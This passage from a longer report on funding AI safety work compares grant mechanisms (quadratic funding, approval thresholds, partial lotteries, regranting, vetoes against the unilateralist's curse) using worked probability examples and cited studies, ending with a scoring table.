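No funder appears to have run a quadratic matching round devoted to AI safety. In 2024 Manifund offered to arrange one for technical projects if a donor was interested, but its list of rounds doesn't include one. The closest is a $1 million round for work on existential risk from AI, described in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. It invited the public to review applications and set aside $100,000 as regranting budgets for the best commenters, but the announcement mentions no quadratic match. The Survival and Flourishing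 Fund's matching pledges follow a set rate, so the match doesn't depend on the number of outside donors.

The argument for the formula doesn't apply well to AI safety, because most people who benefit from the research would not be donors. In the proof, a project's value is the sum of what it is worth to its donors. If a few thousand people in the field took part and considered only their own benefit, that sum would leave out nearly everyone the research might protect.

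These donors would consider the benefit to everyone, and then the proof fails in the opposite direction. If a thousand donors each value a project at its full worth to the world, the formula counts that worth a thousand times, while an equally good project known to only a hundred donors has its worth counted a hundred times. Scaling both matches down to fit the pool doesn't remove the better-known project's advantage.

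Donors also need to be able to judge the projects they fund. A user of a software tool knows whether it works, but few people can tell whether a new method for detecting deception inside a neural network is promising. Donors who can't tell would have to go by reputation, as the Gitcoin managers said their donors did. Researchers would then have a reason to spend time on publicity, and those who are good at it would get more funding.

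The formula works worst for projects that only one expert sees as promising. Suppose an expert in Manifund's round had given the maximum of $800 to an obscure mathematical project, while 80 people gave $10 each to a podcast. Manifund divided its pool in proportion to the squared sum, so the expert's project would have counted for 800 and the podcast for 64,000, giving the podcast 80 times as much from the pool. Gitcoin's version subtracts the donations first, so the mathematical project would have received no match. In the S-process, one recommender that confident could have funded the project without anyone else's agreement.

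The assumption that projects are independent fails here too. A fourth project on detecting deception is worth less if the first three succeed, but people giving $10 each don't coordinate to cover neglected topics. Each would probably give to the best-known group, and matching funds would then increase the imbalance.

Donations from AI company staff could skew the match. If ten times as many people take part from one company as from outside it, and everyone gives the same amount, the projects its staff favour get about a hundred times the match of those outsiders favour. This could happen without coordination if staff sincerely preferred groups that get on well with their employer. Giving more matching money to projects supported by different groups of donors would help, and it might be useful to learn which projects both company staff and the companies' critics support. But because so many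 people in the field know the same organisations, reducing the match for similar donors could also penalise specialists who all recognise good work in their own subject.

Fake accounts are a smaller problem, because the field has only a few thousand people and a funder can invite voters by name. Stopping friends from helping each other is harder. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge something of a paradox, because the formula is supposed to strengthen communities but works as intended only when their members don't already have strong ties.

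The round would also take a lot of the field's time. If each of Manifund's 340 participants spent three hours, they allocated about $200 per hour, a hundredth of what the field's professional grantmakers allocate. That time is well spent only if participants contribute knowledge that the professionals don't have.

### Where many small donors know best

Quadratic funding makes the most sense for things that many people in the field use, such as shared software, conferences, office space and public writing. Users know whether these things have helped them, which a grantmaker can't easily find out. Manifund asked people to judge projects by the value they had already received, which is much easier than judging whether a research plan will succeed. The Tor Project, which makes software for private browsing, has used the formula for a similar purpose, to share a pool among ten internet freedom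 projects.

A round can also show that funders have overlooked something. In *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Buterin compared the winners with the Ethereum Foundation's grants, which mostly paid for technology. Donors had put EthHub, an information site, second, and had supported other educational projects too. He concluded that the foundation had made "a genuine error" in undervaluing such work. He was judging his own invention, and his opinion is the only evidence that the donors were right. But AI safety funders have faced a similar complaint about favouring research over campaigning.

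Lightcone's first place in Manifund's round is a possible example closer to AI safety, since two regrantors later said it had trouble getting money from the usual sources. Its popularity partly reflects who voted, because people active on the Effective Altruism Forum got more money to give and many of them probably also read LessWrong, which Lightcone runs. The result still has some value, because those readers would lose something if the site closed.

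A funder could collect this information without letting the formula decide where the money goes. It could give a few hundred people in the field $100 each to give to projects, then have a grantmaker look into any project that many of them supported but every professional grantmaker had turned down. A trial with 300 people would cost $30,000. Chen also suggested using the public record of who gave to what, and why, to find people who might make good grantmakers.

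## The same applications under different decision rules

The same application can succeed under one of the mechanisms described earlier and fail under another, because they differ in how many people must support it. A regrantor can fund a project alone, New Zealand's Explorer Grants require two yes votes out of three, and quadratic funding gives no match to a project with only one donor.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that the way an organisation combines its members' fallible judgements affects how often it rejects good projects and accepts bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees in which at least k of n members must approve a project.

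Suppose a funder receives 100 applications, 10 of them good, and three evaluators judge each one independently. Each evaluator approves a good application with probability 0.5 and a bad one with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between rules matter.

### One approval or two

If one approval is enough, a good application fails only when all three evaluators reject it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The funder therefore supports 87.5 per cent of the 10 good applications, or 8.75 on average. All three evaluators reject a bad application with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so 27.1 per cent of the 90 bad applications, about 24, also get grants.

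If two of the three must approve, a good application can succeed with three approvals (probability 0.125) or with exactly two (3 × 0.125, since any one of the three can be the dissenter). The total probability is 0.5, so 5 good applications succeed on average. For a bad application, the probability is 0.001 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.028, so about 2.5 of the 90 succeed.

The last column of the table counts how many times somebody has to read an application if evaluators take turns and stop once the outcome is certain.

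| Rule | Grants | Good | Bad | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides alone | 14 | 5 | 9 | 100 |
| Any one of three approves | 33.1 | 8.75 | 24.4 | 261 |
| Two of three approve | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 221 |
| All three approve | 1.3 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 117 |

If money covers only 7.5 grants, the majority rule yields 5 good projects. A random draw among the 33 applications with any approval would yield only 2, because 26 per cent of those are good. If money covers 33 grants, the majority rule leaves three-quarters of it unspent and misses half of the good projects. A majority rule therefore suits a funder that is short of money, and requiring only one approval suits one with plenty of money but few good projects to fund.

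The choice also depends on what a good project is worth. Moving from two approvals to one adds 25.6 grants, of which 3.75 are good. If bad projects are worth nothing, the extra grants are worth making when a good project is worth more than 6.8 times its cost (25.6 / 3.75). By the same calculation, unanimity is best when a good project is worth less than about 1.6 times its cost, and above 53 times the funder should skip the evaluation and fund everything. Sah and Stiglitz likewise found that any scrutiny is undesirable if the applications are valuable enough. That conclusion would not hold for a real funder, because word would spread and many more bad applications would arrive.

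A funder with money for 20 grants can combine the two rules by funding the 7.5 applications with at least two approvals, then drawing lots for the remaining grants among those with exactly one. This funds 6.8 good projects, compared with 5.3 if the funder draws lots for all 20 grants among all applications with at least one approval. Leeds and the Swiss use this middle-band lottery. Brezis (2007), in *Focal randomisation*, proposed instead funding whatever all reviewers like, rejecting whatever none of them like and drawing lots among the rest. With money for 7.5 grants, that version would fund only 2.7 good projects here, because an application with two approvals gets the same odds as one with a single approval.

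Yes-or-no votes lose information, which matters most when money is tight. Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, simulated three evaluators choosing 10 projects out of 100. When the evaluators had the same expertise, about 31 projects got a yes from all three, so the votes couldn't show which 10 were best. Having each evaluator rank the projects and adding up the ranks worked better. It picked the single best project 63 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for averaging scores, because one wildly wrong score can't change a ranking much.

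Sending each project to the closest specialist did better still when the evaluators' knowledge covered the range of projects. With a small budget, that advantage largely disappeared once about 13 per cent of projects went to the wrong person. Such mistakes are easy to make in a field where topics change every year. The simulation also spread quality evenly between −5 and 5, so no project was worth many times as much as another good one. A rule that limits the influence of one extreme opinion is less attractive to a funder looking for hits.

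### The case for a single champion

Venture capital firms, which invest in start-ups, earn most of their returns from a few investments. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms, and 35 replied. For the earliest investments, 60 per cent let one partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30 per cent did so unless a colleague vetoed it. For mature companies, the same firms mostly required a majority or unanimous vote. A later version of the study, *Catching outliers*, reports that the firms said they used the looser rules for early investments to catch outliers.

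Malenko and colleagues explain this with a model in which each partner sees a different feature of the start-up, such as its team or its market. If features vary as people's heights do, an outstanding start-up is usually quite good on every feature, so most partners like it. But if a few features are worth vastly more than the rest, an outstanding start-up usually has one extraordinary feature and several mediocre ones, so most partners are unimpressed. In a simulated fund with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of at least one tenfold return was 55.7 per cent when one partner's support was enough to invest, 20.2 per cent when a majority had to agree and 15 per cent when all five did.

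These figures depend on inputs the researchers chose to resemble venture capital, but the argument also applies to an AI safety proposal with a brilliant mathematical idea and a weak management plan. It fails if partners champion pet projects for private reasons, which is a serious concern in a field where evaluators often know the applicants.

The best evidence from real decisions is mixed. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses three years of scores from an American accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups money and training. The accelerator chose the start-ups with the highest average scores from more than 7,000 applicants, and the researchers worked out which it would have chosen by the highest single score. The average was better at finding good companies in general, while the single score produced more varied results and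 may have been better at finding outliers. But only the companies chosen by average score received the accelerator's money and training, which may explain some of the difference, so the comparison is probably unfair to the single-score rule.

The model also assumes that people vote the same way under every rule. Piezunka and Schilke tested this in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* by asking people to play partners in an investment firm and vote on nine start-ups. Participants approved an average of 2.86 start-ups when they knew one yes was enough and 3.89 when they knew two were necessary, so they were more careful when a single vote could commit the money. The effect was smaller, but still present, when groups talked before voting.

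Suppose evaluators became about a quarter less willing to approve applications once a single approval was enough for funding, so that each approved a good application with probability 0.375 and any other with probability 0.075. The single-approval rule would then fund 26 applications instead of 33, including 7.6 good ones instead of 8.75. That is still many more good projects than under the majority rule, but a funder that loosened its rule would see a smaller change than it expected.

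### What groupthink costs

Suppose the three evaluators always agree because they trained together and read the same things. Every rule then gives the same result as one person deciding alone, which is 14 grants, 5 of them good. Under the single-approval rule, the chance that a good application finds a supporter falls from 87.5 to 50 per cent.

The harm from groupthink is the difference between what independent evaluators and the actual evaluators, whose judgements are correlated, would achieve under the same rule. Under single approval, the funder loses 3.75 good projects, partly offset by making 15 fewer bad grants. Under the majority rule, it still finds 5 good projects but wastes money on 9 bad grants instead of 2.5. If it can afford only 7.5 grants and draws them at random from those 14, it funds 2.7 good projects on average instead of 5.

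Real evaluators fall between these extremes. If they give identical verdicts on half of the applications and judge the rest independently, at least one of them supports a good application 69 per cent of the time. Adding one independent evaluator to three who always agree raises that chance from 50 to 75 per cent.

Evaluators can also differ in what they are good at. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) gives the formula for two evaluators who approve a proposal with different probabilities, a and b. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and the chance that both do is ab. If a specialist would approve a good proposal on treaty verification with probability 0.7 and a generalist with probability 0.1, it gets funded 73 per cent of the time under single approval and 7 per cent under unanimity. If both had the average probability, 0.4, the figures would be 64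 and 16 per cent. Variety among evaluators therefore helps a good proposal when one approval is enough and hurts it when everyone has to agree.

### When evaluators should talk

It doesn't follow that evaluators should never speak to each other, since discussion can correct mistakes as well as spread them. A standard result, the diversity prediction theorem, separates the two effects:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

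Suppose a project is worth 10, and three evaluators put it at 4, 10 and 19. Their average is 11, so the group's squared error is 1, although the individuals' average squared error is 39. They then discuss the project, and because the third evaluator is the most persuasive, the estimates become 13, 14 and 15. The individuals' average squared error drops to about 17, but the group's rises to 16, because the errors no longer cancel out.

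*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) found this pattern to be common. Individuals nearly always became more accurate after exchanging views, even when the group became less accurate. The group's outcome depended on how wrong it was at the start, how concentrated influence was in a few people, and whether those people were the mistaken ones. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) cites experiments on both sides, and *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) notes that social influence often harms accuracy but can help if no one dominates or if a large group splits into small ones.

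*Emergence of Collective Accuracy in Socially Connected Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2024) reaches a more optimistic result. In its model, people who start with slightly better than random information and copy their neighbours still form a majority that is more accurate than any one of them. But if a very large group of people with equally good information voted independently, the majority would almost certainly be right. The model therefore supports consulting a connected group over relying on one person, but not over consulting an independent group.

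Discussion did seem to help at the accelerator. When judges scored applications alone, those who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity, school or former employer gave scores 8 to 11 per cent higher. Fitzgerald and Ray could no longer detect this favouritism after joint interviews and discussion, though the interviews may explain part of the change.

The value of discussing applications depends on how grantmakers then decide what to fund. If regrantors compare notes and then spend their own budgets, each probably chooses better, but together they fund fewer kinds of project. If a panel averages its members' scores, discussion helps only if what the members learn outweighs the loss of independence in their scores.

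### Fitting the mechanisms to the model

Coefficient's process is closest to what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, in which a project has to pass one level before the next level sees it. With two levels, the funder would support 2.5 good applications and 0.9 bad ones after only 114 readings, but it would miss three-quarters of the good projects. The comparison is harsh on Coefficient, because an investigator who spends months on a project makes fewer errors than someone who reads a form. Senior staff also read the investigator's note about the project, so the second judgement isn't independent of the first.

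A peer review panel that averages its scores behaves much like the majority rule, since one enthusiast can rarely outweigh two sceptics. Scores carry more information than votes, so a reviewer who gives a 10 can sometimes rescue a project that two others rate as mediocre. But panel members who discuss applications tend to converge, as they did in the NIH experiment, which brings the panel closer to the case of three people who always agree.

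When recommenders take turns, as in the S-process, each spends a share of the money on projects they approve. If three recommenders share 7.5 grants and pick at random from their own lists, they fund about 2.7 good projects. That is more than the 2 from a lottery among all projects with at least one approval, because a project with two supporters has two chances of being picked, but well below the 5 under majority rule. Real recommenders do better than random picks because they state how much they value each project and can start with their favourites.

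The results of a lottery depend almost entirely on the standard for entering it. New Zealand uses the model's majority rule. If the funder could afford 5 of the 7.5 applications that passed, the draw would fund 3.3 good ones. The British Academy lets about 60 per cent of applications into its draw, a looser standard than any rule in the table, so chance decides much more of the outcome.

Regranting resembles the single-approval rule, but in the model every evaluator reads every application, while regrantors mostly see projects from people they know. A good project that reaches only one regrantor has a 50 per cent chance of approval instead of 87.5 per cent. The advantage of regranting has to come from projects that would never have reached anyone else.

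If the three evaluators were equal donors under quadratic funding, each project's match would be proportional to its number of pairs of supporters. A project with three approvals would get three times the match of one with two, and a project with one approval would get none. About 74 per cent of the match would go to good projects, a higher share than under the majority rule. This favourable result requires donors to read every application and judge it for themselves, instead of giving to names they recognise.

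### Recruiting and shopping around

The model assumes a fixed set of 100 applications, but some grantmakers recruit more. If a grantmaker recruited five more good applicants, the majority rule would fund 7.5 good projects instead of 5. Switching to single approval without recruiting would fund 8.75 good projects, but also 22 more bad ones than the majority rule. Recruiting can therefore help more than changing the rule. However, the recruiter often also judges the project, and few people turn down an applicant they persuaded to apply.

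Applicants can try one funder after another. Suppose five funders each have their own panel of three and require two approvals. If an applicant approaches all five, a good project has a 97 per cent chance of being funded by at least one, and a bad project has a 13 per cent chance, compared with 2.8 per cent at a single funder. However strict each funder is, a project needs only one of them to approve it. This helps unusual projects and applicants whom one panel misjudged, but it also means that no funder's caution can keep a harmful project from getting money elsewhere.

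### The unilateralist's curse

Some grants do harm beyond wasting money, which the comparison so far has ignored. The comments in *Discussion about AI safety funding FB transcript* mention lowering the field's standards of reasoning, adding to the hype around AI and damaging relations with people the field needs to persuade.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) names and models the problem that Mowshowitz met in the S-process, where one mistaken enthusiast can act for everyone. In the model, everyone wants the best for the world, but each person's estimate of an action's value contains random error. If an action's true value is −1 and the errors typically have a size of 1, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four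 people and 87 per cent with twelve.

The authors suggest several remedies. People can share what they know, though this may not produce agreement. They can also act only when their estimate of the value clears a margin of safety. In a version of the model where true values vary about as much as the errors, a person acting alone should go ahead with any estimate above 0, while each of four people should wait for an estimate above 1. Another option is to leave the decision to a vote, or even to an arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest. That person's judgement is no better than anyone else's, but letting them decide removes the bias towards acting.

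Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. A lighter veto blocks a project only if several people object that it would do harm. Objections that it would achieve little don't count. Suppose one of twelve evaluators wants to fund a project, and each of the other eleven would object with probability 0.4 if it is harmful and 0.05 if it is good.

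| Objections needed to stop a grant | Harmful projects stopped | Good projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 43% |
| 2 | 97% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 1.5% |

Requiring two or three objections to block a proposal, rather than one, keeps most of the protection while blocking far fewer good projects. Unusual projects are more likely to be blocked. If each colleague had a 15 per cent chance of mistaking a good but odd proposal for a harmful one, a two-objection rule would block it about half the time, and a three-objection rule 22 per cent of the time. The protection is also weaker when colleagues share blind spots, because they may all miss the same danger.

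Some funders have used a veto, as the FTX Future Fund did when its staff screened regrants for harm. The veto appears to be mostly a formality at the venture capital firms that Malenko and colleagues surveyed, since at 90 per cent of them one enthusiastic partner was in practice enough to approve the earliest investments.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* questions whether the curse calls for much caution, since mavericks who acted against the majority have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" their principle would have improved history. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged dissent so strongly that some recklessness was useful. Central control doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, made the grant to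 OpenAI that its critics regret. A veto is most useful for political campaigns, where mistakes are hardest to reverse.

### Scores on the five tests

The final table scores the mechanisms on the five tests. The word in brackets shows how strong the evidence is. "Strong" means several good studies or a mathematical result confirmed in practice, "moderate" means one good study or a clear public record, and "weak" means theory, analogy or a few selected cases. The scores are judgements, and much of the better evidence comes from medicine and computer science.

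Peer review scores low on finding hits because it has trouble with strong and very new applications, although the NIH evidence on high-impact papers counts in its favour. Regranting scores badly on evaluator time per dollar, even though much of that time comes from people with other jobs. The lottery's score for variety is based on the wider range of people who applied to the British Academy, not on any measure of their ideas.

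| Mechanism | Finds hits | Keeps approaches varied | Decides quickly | Saves evaluator time per dollar | Resists favouritism and gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional grantmakers | Fair (weak) | Poor (moderate) | Fair (moderate) | Good (weak) | Poor (weak) |
| Peer review | Poor (moderate) | Fair (weak) | Poor (moderate) | Poor (strong) | Fair (moderate) |
| S-process | Good (weak) | Good (weak) | Fair (moderate) | Good (weak) | Fair (weak) |
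| Partial lottery | Fair (weak) | Good (moderate) | Fair (weak) | Fair (weak) | Good (moderate) |
| Regranting | Good (weak) | Fair (moderate) | Good (moderate) | Poor (weak) | Poor (moderate) |
| Quadratic funding | Poor (weak) | Poor (moderate) | Fair (weak) | Poor (weak) | Poor (strong) |
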